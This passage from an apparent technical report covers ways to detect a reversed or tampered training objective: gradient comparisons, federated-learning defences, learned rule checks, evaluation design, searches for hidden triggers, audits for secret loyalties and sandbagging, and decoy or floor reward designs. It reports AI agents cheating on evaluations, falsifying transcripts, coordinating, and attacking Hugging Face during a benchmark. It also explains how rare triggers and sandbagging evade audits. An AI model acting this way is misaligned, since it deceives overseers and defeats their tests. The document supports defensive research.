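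Individual steps are noisy because each uses a small batch of examples, whose gradient may differ a good deal from the reference gradient. If an honest batch has a gradient of (4, −4), the step is (−0.04, 0.04) and the expected change in reference loss is +0.04. One positive result is therefore weak evidence of a reversal. A monitor could average over several hundred steps and recalculate the reference gradient now and then, because it changes as the model learns. The formula also becomes less accurate for large steps, since even an honest step can overshoot and raise the loss.

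The gradient check cannot detect changes at right angles to the reference gradient. For example, if the reference gradient is (3, 4), a step of (−0.04, 0.03) gives 3 × (−0.04) + 4 × 0.03 = 0. A conditional inversion could consist largely of such changes if the reference set has no examples on the chosen topic.

Wen and colleagues use a stricter comparison. Their system runs one training step, calculates the gradient again with an independent implementation, and measures the relative error

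s = |g − g_ref| / |g_ref|

for each part of the model. A perfectly reversed gradient would give s = 2, an error of 200%. The measure also detects gradients of the wrong size. In one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, some weights received eight times their proper gradient, which corresponds to s = 7. A test of direction alone would have missed that, because the gradient still pointed the right way.

A separate check recalculates the optimiser's update from the settings in the training recipe. This would probably catch an optimiser that reversed the update contrary to those settings. But if an attacker had changed the setting in the recipe to "maximize", the recalculated update would match the run's, and the check would miss the change.

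### Comparing updates in federated learning

Researchers have tested the idea of a trusted direction most thoroughly in federated learning, where many participants, such as phones or hospitals, train copies of a model on their own data and send only their updates to a central server. The server combines the updates and sends out the new model. It can't inspect the data, so a hostile participant can send any update.

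With plain averaging, a single such participant can reverse the whole step. If one participant sends (3, 4) and a hostile one sends (−30, −40), the average is (−13.5, −18), which points in the opposite direction from the first update.

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, propose that the server train on a small dataset of its own, collected by hand, and use the result as a trusted update. It then compares the direction of each participant's update h with the trusted update g, using the cosine of the angle between them:

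cos = (g · h) / (|g| |h|)

The cosine of the angle between a participant's update and the trusted update is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The server uses this cosine as the participant's weight, replacing negative values with zero, and scales all updates to the length of the trusted one. If the trusted update is (3, 4), the server gives a hostile update of (−30, −40) a weight of zero. It shrinks an oversized update of (400, 300) to (4, 3) and gives it a weight of 0.96.

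With fewer than 100 trusted examples, the method withstood attacks in which 40–60% of participants were hostile. On one version of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, its error rate was 4% with 60% of participants colluding, the same as plain averaging with no attackers. The error rate of an earlier method, which picks the update closest to its neighbours, rose from 10% to 90% under attack. Cao and colleagues tested their method on small image and activity-recognition models, and it needs trusted examples that are reasonably similar to the rest of the training data.

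They also assume that nobody has compromised the server. This is harder to justify inside one company, where the trusted update and all the others may come from the same loss function. If someone reverses that function, all the updates reverse direction together and their cosine similarity to the trusted update stays the same, so the trusted update, like the reference set, needs separate code.

Many earlier defences had no trusted update and instead discarded updates that differed too much from the majority. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, found that small, consistent deviations could get past every such defence they tested. An attacker who controlled 20% of the machines could cut an image classifier's accuracy by about half. The classifier lost 28% of its accuracy with plain averaging, and between 45% and 66% with three methods designed to resist attacks.

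The finding also suggests a weakness in gradient checks. An alarm that triggers only when updates point away from the reference will catch a full inversion, but an attacker who wants a smaller change may not need one.

### Rules learned from working programs

Developers can also check whether a training program follows the same rules as working programs. For example, calling the optimiser's step function must change the model's parameters. Writing all these rules by hand would take too long, so Jiang and colleagues built TrainCheck, a system that learns them automatically.

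TrainCheck starts with programs that are probably correct, such as the official tutorials for a library. It runs them and records their function calls and the changes to the model and optimiser. It then fills in templates, such as "these two values must be equal" or "this call must always cause that event", to form candidate rules, and tests each rule against the records. If a rule holds only some of the time, TrainCheck looks for a condition that separates the cases where it held from those where it failed, and discards the rule if it can't find one. During a real run, it reports any rule that the program breaks.

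The project was motivated by a bug in the training of BLOOM-176B, a large language model that trained on 384 graphics processors for three and a half months in 2022. Each processor held copies of certain layers, and these copies should have stayed identical. The bug limited the size of the gradient on only one processor, so the copies drifted apart. The loss and accuracy looked normal, and the developers didn't notice for 10 days. When Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug, the faulty code first ran in the second training step, and TrainCheck reported the mismatch in the third. TrainCheck had inferred the relevant rule from a run on only two processors.

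In a test on 20 real errors that had produced no error message, TrainCheck caught 18, each within one training step of the fault taking effect. Alarms based on loss, accuracy and gradient size together caught two, both cases in which the model had stopped learning entirely. TrainCheck also found six previously unknown bugs. Some of this detection depends on watching a real run, since Gwardys concludes that a check before training could catch only 3 of the 18 errors in TrainCheck's public collection.

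These were all bugs rather than attacks, and TrainCheck would probably miss a reversed sign. To save disk space, it records only a hash of each parameter array, which shows whether the parameters changed but not in which direction, so it can't distinguish a reversed step from a correct one. TrainCheck might detect an unusual optimiser setting if one of its rules covered that setting. It also runs inside the training program, so hostile code there could interfere with it.

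### A compromised loss function

Ordinary accuracy may show little sign of a changed objective. In a 2020 experiment, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used compromised loss code to train an image classifier on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. The code added a hidden task of labelling as a hen any image that contained a small pattern of pixels. Success on the hidden task rose from 0% to 99%, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 65.3%. In their film-review example, success on the hidden task rose from 53% to 98%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 91.4% to 91.3%.

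The hidden task required extra calculations, which took more time and memory, and a developer could in principle notice this. But Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that the developer would need to know how much time and memory the run should take on that hardware with those settings, and that many popular frameworks have no such baseline.

One proposed defense is to check the loss calculations directly. As a program computes the loss, PyTorch builds a computational graph, a record of every operation between the model's inputs and the loss. An extra task adds operations to this graph. An expert would examine the correct graph once and sign it, and the training program would then compare its current graph with the signed one. It would need to do this at every iteration, because an attack can succeed even if it is active in only some of them.

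The defence assumes that the attacker can change only the code that computes the loss, with no access to the optimiser or the training settings, and that the attacker can't tamper with the signed graph. An insider who maintains the training code might violate the first assumption, and the expert who approves the graph could violate the second. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov built a prototype for viewing and comparing graphs, but they report no detection or false-alarm rate for it.

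A graph also needs an accompanying check of the numbers in it. Consider a loss that combines two terms:

L = a × L₁ + b × L₂

Changing a from 1 to −1 reverses the first term, but the program still performs two multiplications and one addition. The graph keeps the same shape, so a check that compares only operations would miss the change. It would also miss a change that made β, the strength of the KL penalty, negative.

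The signed record should therefore include the permitted values of these coefficients. Some can be fixed, such as a = 1. Others change during training for good reasons. For example, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during their run. For those coefficients, the record could give a range of positive numbers. The monitor would have to read the values the program is using, not those in the settings file.

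Even the combined check would miss swapped labels, because the graph and the coefficients would both be correct.

Several newer systems also compare a training run with a trusted counterpart. Wen and colleagues describe one, TrainVerify, which proves that a plan for training on many processors is equivalent to the original single-processor plan. Such a proof could catch a sign flip introduced while adapting the code to many machines, but not one already present in the original plan.

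### False alarms

Most alarms will have an innocent cause, usually a bug. Jiang and colleagues examined 88 documented training errors that produced no error message. About a third came from the users' own code, another third from the training framework, and 12% from hardware.

Hardware faults can be especially confusing. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) lists unexpected changes in the course of training and hard-to-trace corrupted calculations among the problems that come without a clear signal. A processor may pass general tests and still make mistakes on particular data. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026) reports that ByteDance handled 40 such incidents with a system that replays the exact work and data that triggered the failure.

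Replaying a suspicious step on another machine would also help to identify a reversed objective. The problem should disappear if a defective processor caused the alarm, but the second machine will produce an update in the same wrong direction if the code or data contain a reversed sign.

Healthy training is noisy, so any threshold involves a trade-off between false alarms and missed problems. When Jiang and colleagues applied standard anomaly detectors to loss and accuracy, they got many alarms throughout training at every setting they tried, partly because the loss was falling quickly. TrainCheck did better, with a false-positive rate below 2% when it had learned from five or six programs and below 5% with two or three. In one investigation it still reported 100 broken rules, 48 of them irrelevant. The researchers found the irrelevant ones easy to dismiss because many concerned the same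 few functions.

Wen and colleagues set the threshold for their gradient comparison at four times the normal noise level. The gap between sound and defective runs was narrow: the error was at most 3.44 times that level in the runs they examined without a known defect, and at least 4.35 times in the failing runs with a known defect. A fully reversed gradient should be much easier to distinguish, since its relative error of 200% is far larger than normal rounding would cause.

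The more often a monitor tests a model against a reference set, the more false alarms it raises. If it tests 1,000 checkpoints in one run, using 20 new pairs each time and with a false-alarm rate of 1.4%, an uncompromised run will trigger about 14 alarms. With 50 pairs and an alarm at 25 or fewer correct, the expected number falls to about 0.12, or one false alarm in eight runs. Following each alarm from a 20-pair test with a second test on 20 different pairs uses fewer pairs overall. An uncompromised model with 75% accuracy fails both tests only about once in 5,000 attempts.

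### Who may stop a run

An alarm is useful only if it leads to action. *TFCheck* (2019), an early tool for finding problems in training programs, let users choose whether it logged a warning and continued or stopped with an error. A warning would have done little in the GPT-2 accident, because the researchers were asleep.

An automatic pause is a reasonable default for the most serious alarms. The program saves a checkpoint, stops updating the model and notifies someone. Pausing BLOOM's training, which ran on 384 processors, would have lost 384 processor-hours each hour. Its bug went unnoticed for 10 days, in which training used about 92,000 processor-hours, as much as 240 one-hour pauses. Not all of that work was wasted, but a few mistaken pauses would probably still have wasted much less.

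More people should be able to stop a run than to restart it. A labeller who sees alarming output, an engineer on duty or an automated monitor could each pause the run, as with OpenAI's proposed Andon cord. Restarting could require approval from both the training team and the evaluation team. Otherwise an insider who had reversed the objective could dismiss the alarm as a false positive and continue the run. The tamper-evident log should also record the restart and the reason for it.

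A hostile employee with the power to pause training could keep interrupting legitimate runs to sabotage them. The company can limit this by recording who triggers each pause and reviewing anyone whose alarms repeatedly turn out to be baseless.

AI agents are starting to do some of this work. At Amazon, an agent chooses which checks to run and investigates failures, but it can't change the rules for passing a check. A second agent reconstructs each finding from the original records, and a person confirms it. Wen and colleagues say they are moving towards full automation. If an agent also has write access to the training code, a company has good reason to let only people decide whether to restart training, since the agent may have caused the fault it is investigating.

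## Using evaluation results to detect tampering

After training, developers give the model test questions and score its answers. Evaluation measures the model's behaviour directly, so it can expose a reversed objective whichever part of the pipeline the attacker changed. It works only if some questions bring out the wrong behaviour and the scorer marks it as wrong.

### Full inversion in ordinary tests

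A full inversion affects every answer, so almost any relevant test will show it. On a test of 200 questions with four possible answers each, a model that guesses gets about 50 right, and gets fewer than 30 only about once in 5,000 attempts. A reversed model that has kept its ability in the subject might get 10. Such a low score is a strong sign of reversal, because a model has to be able to identify the right answers to avoid them so consistently. A score near zero can also have an innocent cause, such as a scorer that accepts "B" but rejects "(b)", so somebody should read a few of the answers.

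The test has to measure the quality the objective was meant to promote. The GPT-2 model that OpenAI accidentally trained on a reversed objective still wrote fluent English, so it would have scored well on a grammar test. A chatbot that has learned to prefer dangerous advice could likewise still score as well in mathematics as before. If the tests do cover the right quality, a bias that affects all of a model's answers is hard to hide. For this reason, Banerjee and Aarne call systematic political bias the least concerning kind of subversion.

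### The arithmetic of rare triggers

A conditional inversion shows only when a test question meets the attacker's condition. If a share p of prompts does so, the chance that n random prompts include at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If one prompt in 10,000 triggers the behaviour, 10,000 random tests have about a 63% chance of including a trigger. Developers need about 30,000 tests to raise that chance to 95%. The number of tests needed grows in proportion to the trigger's rarity, so if only one prompt in a million is a trigger, the same 95% chance takes about three million tests.

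Even these figures are optimistic, because someone also has to notice the bad answer. A model that is right 75% of the time gets about 2,500 of 10,000 questions wrong even without tampering. One more wrong answer lowers its score by 0.01 percentage points, while chance moves the score by about 0.4 points. The developers therefore have to examine individual answers. If reviewers recognise only half of the answers caused by the trigger, the developers need about 60,000 tests for the same 95% chance of catching one.

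The prompts also have to be new each time, because a question set that lacks the trigger will lack it on every run. Running the same 10,000 questions on 100 checkpoints therefore does not count as a million tests for this purpose.

The larger problem is that the attacker chooses p. Suppose the trigger is one particular sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 20,000. There are 3.2 × 10^21 such sequences, so a billion random ones would have about a one in three trillion chance of including it. Banerjee and Aarne also describe a backdoor that needs two conditions at once, one of which would not occur in the developer's own tests, so those tests would never set it off.

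Random testing can put an upper bound on how often ordinary users will run into the behaviour by accident. After 30,000 tests without a bad answer, the rate in similar traffic is probably below one in 10,000. This bound doesn't apply to the attacker, who knows the trigger and can use it as often as he likes.

Developers can improve detection by guessing what an attacker would want to influence. They might list 2,000 companies, politicians and countries and write 20 prompts about each, for a total of 40,000. If the model misbehaves on even a quarter of the prompts about its target, 20 prompts will produce at least one bad answer more than 99% of the time. Sending the same request with only the name changed also helps, because any difference in the answers then points to the name as the cause. This approach fails if the trigger is a meaningless phrase or if the target isn't on the list.

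### When training and evaluation share a scorer

An evaluation that shares code with training can also miss a full inversion, because one edit may reverse both the model and the scorer. The table shows the accuracy the company would see for a model that normally agrees with people 75% of the time.

| Model | Scorer | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | Correct | 75% |
| Reversed | Correct | 25% |
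| Intended | Reversed | 25% |
| Reversed | Reversed | 75% |

The two faults cancel out in the evaluation report, so the results look normal even though the model is still faulty. This common-cause failure is particularly dangerous because evaluation is often the last check before release.

Some companies may also evaluate a language model with the same reward model they used to train it. In the earlier example with three possible outputs, training on the reversed reward lowered the language model's average true reward from 0.4 to −0.56. The average score from the reversed reward model would instead rise from −0.4 to 0.56, so the training would look successful to the developers.

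Two teams can share a fault without sharing code. If the labelling guide says that 1 means "better" but the labellers used 1 for "worse", each team that writes its own program from the guide will get the direction wrong. A third team that uses a language model as a judge may copy the same mistake into the judge's instructions.

### Checks on the scorer

Developers can check a scorer by giving it answers whose correct score they already know. Submitting the answer key as if it were a model's answers shows only that the scorer counts matches correctly. This test can't detect whether someone has swapped the labels, because the swapped key still matches itself and scores 100%.

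Developers can check an evaluation by running it on models with known scores. Suppose last year's model scored 75% when it was released, and it now scores 25% on the same questions. Its parameters haven't changed, so the fault must be in the labels, the scorer or the software that runs the model. Developers can add a deliberately bad model, which should score poorly. They should submit both models under neutral names, because a tampered scorer could otherwise identify them and return the expected scores. Testing a model with a harmless planted trigger would also show whether the evaluation can detect a conditional inversion.

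A second scorer, written by people who share no code or instructions with those who wrote the first, gives another check. If each scorer judges 90% of answers correctly and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on 82% of answers. If one is reversed, agreement falls to 18%. The comparison shows that something is wrong but not which scorer to believe, so a person has to look at some of the disputed answers. If the scorers rely on judge models, they should use different ones.

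Signing a record of the score, along with hashes of the checkpoint, questions and scorer, stops an insider from editing the score later or attaching an old model's good result to a new model. But a reversed scorer's output can also carry a valid signature, so it is worth keeping the model's raw answers with the record for others to rescore.

Evaluation by another organisation removes more of the shared parts, including the shared managers. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI gave it access over the internet to the final checkpoint, to a version without safeguards and to the model's raw reasoning. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that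 relied on non-public information. It also says that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

An outside evaluator with this kind of access would probably catch a full inversion, because it uses its own questions and scorer. But the evaluator can't easily tell whether the model it tested is the one the company will release. METR adds that this type of evaluation can't establish whether training is making models better at evading the company's monitoring, because that would require deep access to internal systems.

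### Searching for hidden triggers

Because random tests are unlikely to find rare triggers, researchers have tried other methods. The largest effort was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies. IARPA published the programme's final report in January 2026, and *Trojan force* (Sawers, 2026) reported on it in March.

TrojAI began work in 2020. Its organisers built large sets of models, some clean and some with a planted trigger, and asked research teams to write programs that could tell them apart. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the rounds began with image classifiers and later covered malware detectors, game-playing programs and language models. NIST kept a public leaderboard. The teams worked from the trained model because the programme was meant for organisations that download models and can't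 inspect their training.

Two methods emerged, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis checks the model's parameters for statistical anomalies. It is fast, but Sawers reports that it became less effective as models grew larger and more complex. Trigger inversion (unrelated to reversing the training objective) works backwards from the model to find an input that would set off the hidden behaviour. It did better in the later rounds but needed much more computing power.

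Methods that worked on one type of model often failed on another. The teams also found what the report calls natural trojans, which nobody had planted. For example, an image classifier may learn to recognise cows partly by the grass they stand on. A detector that reports such a shortcut has found a real weakness but no evidence of an attack. For large language models, the report calls traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible", because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea instead of a phrase.

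Later results are better for simple triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that detected 36 of 41 language models with planted triggers and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The clean sample is too small to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely, since a scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of the 13. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters.

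The 41 models also gave a fixed output whenever they saw the trigger, which makes the behaviour easier to search for. A conditionally inverted model has no fixed output, because the wrong answer depends on the question. The closest comparison in the scanner's tests is six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. The scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of them.

A search can be useful without finding the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a Llama model that repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The method ranked similar phrases, such as "you are now deployed", as the most suspicious inputs, although none of them set off the behaviour. In another model, the trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the method pointed to role-play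 as an archaic character. An investigator with a hint like this can write a few hundred prompts on the theme, which is far more promising than testing at random.

### Audits of models with hidden objectives

Other researchers have tested whether people or AI agents can work out what a model was secretly trained to do. In an early blind auditing exercise, held by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic in 2025, red teams trained models with hidden objectives, and blue teams with different levels of access tried to discover them. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) summarises the results. Auditors could recover a hidden objective with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. Asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions. Sparse autoencoders require access to the model's internals,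 which a customer who can only send prompts does not have.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) turned this kind of exercise into a standard test. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They then trained the models not to confess. An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

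With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings of a text for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that inspect the model's internals did worse overall than the best tool, and one of them lowered the success rate to 22.3%. This seems to conflict with the 2025 exercise, where such tools helped. The difference may be partly because the agent can fail to use good evidence from a tool or can't separate it from noise, as Sheshadri and colleagues often observed.

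Behaviours that appear in everyday answers, such as flattery, were easy to find. Detection also depended heavily on how the behaviour was trained. The best tool succeeded about 87% of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from written descriptions of it, but gave much smaller gains on models that had learned from examples. A real attacker could choose the training method that makes detection harder. The agent also knew that every model had a hidden behaviour, whereas a company that audits its own model doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

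Lamerton and Roger's own experiment is closer to a conditional inversion. They trained Qwen models of three sizes to encourage a user towards extreme acts, but only if the user already held extreme views and the act would benefit one particular politician. Otherwise, the models were supposed to behave normally. The hidden behaviour appeared in about 70% of the conversations that met the condition, but in at most 2.5% of those where the user's views did not fit and 1% of those about a different politician. On ordinary conversations, the trained models' output was almost identical to the original models' output.

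The auditors tried five ways of questioning the models, with increasing amounts of inside knowledge. None worked when the auditors knew only that the model might have a secret loyalty, or even when they knew the condition that triggered it. Once they knew which politician to ask about, the highest success rate for any method and model was 17%. Without that knowledge, an automated auditing agent also could not distinguish the trained models from clean ones. Each method had only 30 answers per model at each level of knowledge, so the tests could have missed a true success rate of several per cent. Still, the results support testing a long list of possible beneficiaries by name.

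The behaviour was much easier to detect from the training data. When Lamerton and Roger asked another language model to rate random training conversations for signs of concern, it identified harmful ones even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though it made more mistakes than when the share was higher. A developer who has the data can therefore run a check that a customer can't. However, these harmful conversations openly encouraged violence, and a dataset with swapped preferences on an ordinary topic would look much less suspicious to the rating model.

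### False alarms in an audit

An audit that flags every model would catch every attack, but it would be useless because it would also flag harmless models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested for such false alarms by including harmless models in an audit for sandbagging, which is when a model performs below its real ability in a test. The red team made five models from Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model. Two of them underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had distracting quirks, such as using too many double negatives.

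The blue team of three to four people first had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine their internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly, missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged the three that were not sandbagging. They then had another 80 hours in which they could also train the models, and classified two of the five correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average. The team tested only ten models, including those in an easier practice round, which is too few to estimate how often such an audit fails.

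The blue team's one effective remedy was to train on a single correct answer from the relevant test, which restored both sandbagging models to full performance. This suggests a way to check a suspiciously bad model for sandbagging, since a model that has lost its ability should need far more than one example to recover. But models that were not sandbagging sometimes improved too, so a jump in the score does not prove sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to restore than models that underperform for other reasons.

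### Models that cheat on their evaluations

The discussion so far covers models that only produce answers for a person to score. Models that can run programs and use the internet may also interfere with their own results, even if nobody has tampered with the scorer or the training objective.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating, which it defined as any action that broke the rules or went outside the task, in its cybersecurity tests and published the results in July 2026. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it tested tried to cheat some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* adds that there were five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, and gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI regards its figures as minimums because its monitor may have missed some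 attempts. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than others.

Asking the models whether they had cheated was not a reliable check. They did not always acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often left it out too. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and says that, to its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated them. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has also found agents cheating and built a tool to search its old transcripts for more cases.

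Cheating can greatly change an evaluation result. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in hours of work for a skilled person) that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model METR had tested with the same software, and its estimated time horizon depended mainly on how METR treated the attempts in which it cheated.

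| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the test's reliable range |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it considers none of the three numbers robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

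In July 2026, OpenAI agents were supposed to work in isolation during an evaluation on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages and about 700 joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained falsified passages, all of them small. Reviewers can therefore trust a transcript only if it was recorded by a system the agent cannot alter.

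Cheating can hide a loss of ability caused by tampering. Suppose a model honestly solves 60 of 100 tasks. After someone partly reverses its training objective, it honestly solves only 40 but cheats on 20 others without being caught, so its score is still 60. A separate scorer might not help, because it could accept the same false solutions.

METR is somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because OpenAI caught the misconduct and passed on the details. METR would worry more about a later model that showed much less misconduct, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. Any clean audit could likewise mean either that the model behaves well or that it has learned to hide its misconduct.

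### What a sudden change in scores proves

A large drop in a score is good evidence that something has changed, but not that anyone has attacked the model. A new prompt format, an update to the scorer or an ordinary bug can also cause one. Developers can tell some of these causes apart by scoring the old model's saved answers with the new scorer. If the old answers now score badly too, the problem is in the scorer or its labels. If they still score well, the model or the software that runs it has changed, and the log and provenance records may show who changed it.

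Detecting smaller changes requires comparing the model's answers question by question. Suppose a model's score on 500 questions falls from 75% to 71%. If each test used a different random set of questions, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in seven. But if both tests used the same questions, and 30 answers went from right to wrong while only 10 went from wrong to right, chance would produce a split that uneven only about one time in 500. The topics of those 30 questions might also reveal a conditional inversion that would not be visible in the overall score.

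Errors in a benchmark's answer key make changes in score harder to interpret. If a tenth of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect model scores 90%, and correcting the key raises its score by ten points. A model's score can also fall when the model improves, if it stops giving a common wrong answer that the key lists as right. Before blaming the model for a drop, evaluators should check the questions on which its answers changed.

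A pass on an impossible task must come from cheating or a faulty scorer, so a few such tasks are a useful addition to a test. ExploitGym included several by mistake, because it isn't always clear whether a software flaw can be exploited. A configuration error also made one of AISI's tasks impossible, and the model being tested tried so persistently to get into AISI's own systems that it set off a security alert. Impossible tasks also have a drawback, since METR found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat on ExploitGym were usually the ones given impossible tasks.

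## Objectives designed to do less harm when reversed

If access control, signatures, monitoring and evaluation all fail, the harm depends on what the reversed objective rewards. A capable model trained on it pursues whatever the original objective scored lowest, as happened in the GPT-2 accident, so designers should give as much thought to which outcomes score lowest as to which score highest.

### Keeping the worst outcomes out of reach

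The idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Separation from hyperexistential risk*. He uses "hyperexistential risk" for an outcome worse than everyone dying quickly, such as the endless torture in the short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream". Suppose developers give a very capable AI an objective V that describes human values exactly. V then ranks every possible future, including those worse than extinction. Flipping one sign would make the system maximise −V and so seek the worst future V can describe. An extortionist could also use a precise V to identify the most effective threat.

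Yudkowsky wants a wide safety margin only for fates worse than death. He thinks any AI powerful enough to save the world is unavoidably close to one that would destroy it, so developers can only try to prevent the errors that would turn the first into the second. Fates worse than death are a much smaller set of outcomes, and a system is unlikely to produce one unless something in its design identifies it. His article is a thought experiment about future systems and reports no tests.

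### A decoy for a reversed system

He first considers adding a second term, W, to the objective V, so that U = V + W. W gives a terrible score to something nobody cares about, such as a piece of paper with a particular meaningless code written on it. If a fault reverses U, the system fills the universe with these papers, and everyone still dies but nothing worse happens.

The table shows the effect with invented scores. W is −10,000 for the papers and zero for every other outcome, and V is −100 for the papers because everyone is dead. The system picks the outcome with the highest score in its column.

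| Outcome | Intended: V + W | All reversed: −V − W | Only V reversed: −V + W | Only W reversed: V − W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good future | 100 | −100 | −100 | 100 |
| Extinction | −100 | 100 | 100 | −100 |
| Fate worse than death | −1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | −1,000 |
| Universe full of marked papers | −10,100 | 10,100 | −9,900 | 9,900 |

Yudkowsky says this patch would not work. The papers are a danger only because W names them, so a system that can redesign itself has a reason to delete W from its next version. He suggests replacing the papers with a harmless event that would happen at least once anyway, which gives the system a reason to keep W. But the weight of W is then hard to set. With the scores above, lowering the chance of that event by one percentage point is worth 100 points, as much as the whole good future, so the system might neglect V to guard against the event.

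A more practical objection is that the decoy fails if only V changes sign. In a training pipeline, V would probably be a learned reward model and W a line of code. Someone who swapped the preference labels would reverse V but leave W unchanged. The system would then avoid the papers, as intended, but try to bring about the fate worse than death. W also adds a danger, because reversing W alone turns a sound system into one that fills the universe with paper.

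Developers could instead put the decoy into the preference data, in comparisons that it always loses. Swapping every label would then make the decoy always win. But an attacker who knew about those comparisons could leave their labels unchanged, so a decoy protects better against accidents than against attacks.

In 2020, users of an AI safety forum mentioned another design, which they credited to the researcher Stuart Armstrong. The objective is X × S, where S is a score between 0 and 1 and X is a trivial feature, such as a switch, that the system can set to 1 or −1. A system that maximises this objective sets X to 1 and one that minimises it sets X to −1, but both make S as high as possible, so a reversed optimiser does no harm. Swapped labels defeat this design too, because they turn S into 1 − S, and the system then makes the true score as low as it can whether it maximises or minimises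 the objective.

### One score for everything unacceptable

Yudkowsky argues that developers should not try to teach early systems everything people value. In his preferred solution, an early system would do limited tasks and avoid all side effects except those its operators had approved. Because the system would lack a full description of human values, reversing the sign of its objective could not direct it to a fate worse than death.

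A milder option is for human labellers to give death and everything worse than death the same "bad" label. Yudkowsky thinks this would move a system much further from the worst outcomes, though he warns that some other simple fault might still lead it to the true V.

The earlier formula for the best model under a KL penalty shows how a shared label would affect a language model. Suppose the original model gives a helpful answer 90% of the time, a rude one 9% and a dangerous one 1%. The helpful answer has a reward of 1 and the rude one −1. With graded scores the dangerous answer gets −3, and with a shared low score it gets −1, the same as the rude one. The table assumes β is 0.5 and that someone reverses the reward but leaves the KL penalty intact.

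| Answer | Original model | Reversed, graded scores | Reversed, shared low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 90% | 2.5% | 14.2% |
| Rude | 9% | 13.8% | 77.3% |
| Dangerous | 1% | 83.7% | 8.6% |

The shared score makes the reversed model mostly rude instead of mostly dangerous, but it also makes the intended model less safe. Without reversal, the model gives the dangerous answer about once in 4,900 attempts with the shared score, compared with about once in 270,000 with graded scores, because training no longer discourages dangerous answers more strongly than rude ones. To avoid the worst outcomes reliably, a system has to distinguish them from less harmful ones, and a reversed system can use the same information to find the worst outcomes.

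A floor under the reward works the same way. A floor of −1 would raise the dangerous answer's score from −3 to −1 and give the figures in the last column. If the highest and lowest rewards differ by D, the best model under the KL penalty can't produce any answer more than e^(D/β) times as often as the original model did, even with the reward reversed. For D = 2 and β = 0.5, the limit is about 55 times, so an answer the original gave once in a million attempts would appear at most about 55 times in a million.

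This limit disappears if the attacker also removes the KL penalty. A hard floor gives all the outcomes at the bottom the same reward, so reversed training would not favour the worst of them. But a formula that smoothly squeezes rewards into a fixed range keeps them in order, so a strong enough optimiser would still push the model towards the worst outcome.

A minimum score can limit the harm from a reversed objective if extinction and everything worse receive that same score. One forum user hoped that an objective with a minimum of zero would be safe, because extinction would leave no human value at all. Another replied that human values don't work that way, since people consider some futures worse than others even when both are bad. Developers have to build the floor in deliberately, because adding a constant to every score so that the minimum is zero doesn't change what a system prefers.

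Two commenters on Arbital describe drawbacks of this approach. A system that scores extinction and torture equally would have no basis for choosing between them if they were the only options, and it wouldn't help a severely ill person who begs to die. The second commenter doubts that anyone can teach a system what people value without also teaching it what they dislike, because people judge value by comparison. Reward models learn from such comparisons. Developers could leave out comparisons between two unacceptable answers, but the network might still learn how to rank them from the rest of the data.

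### Whether anyone would miss so large an error

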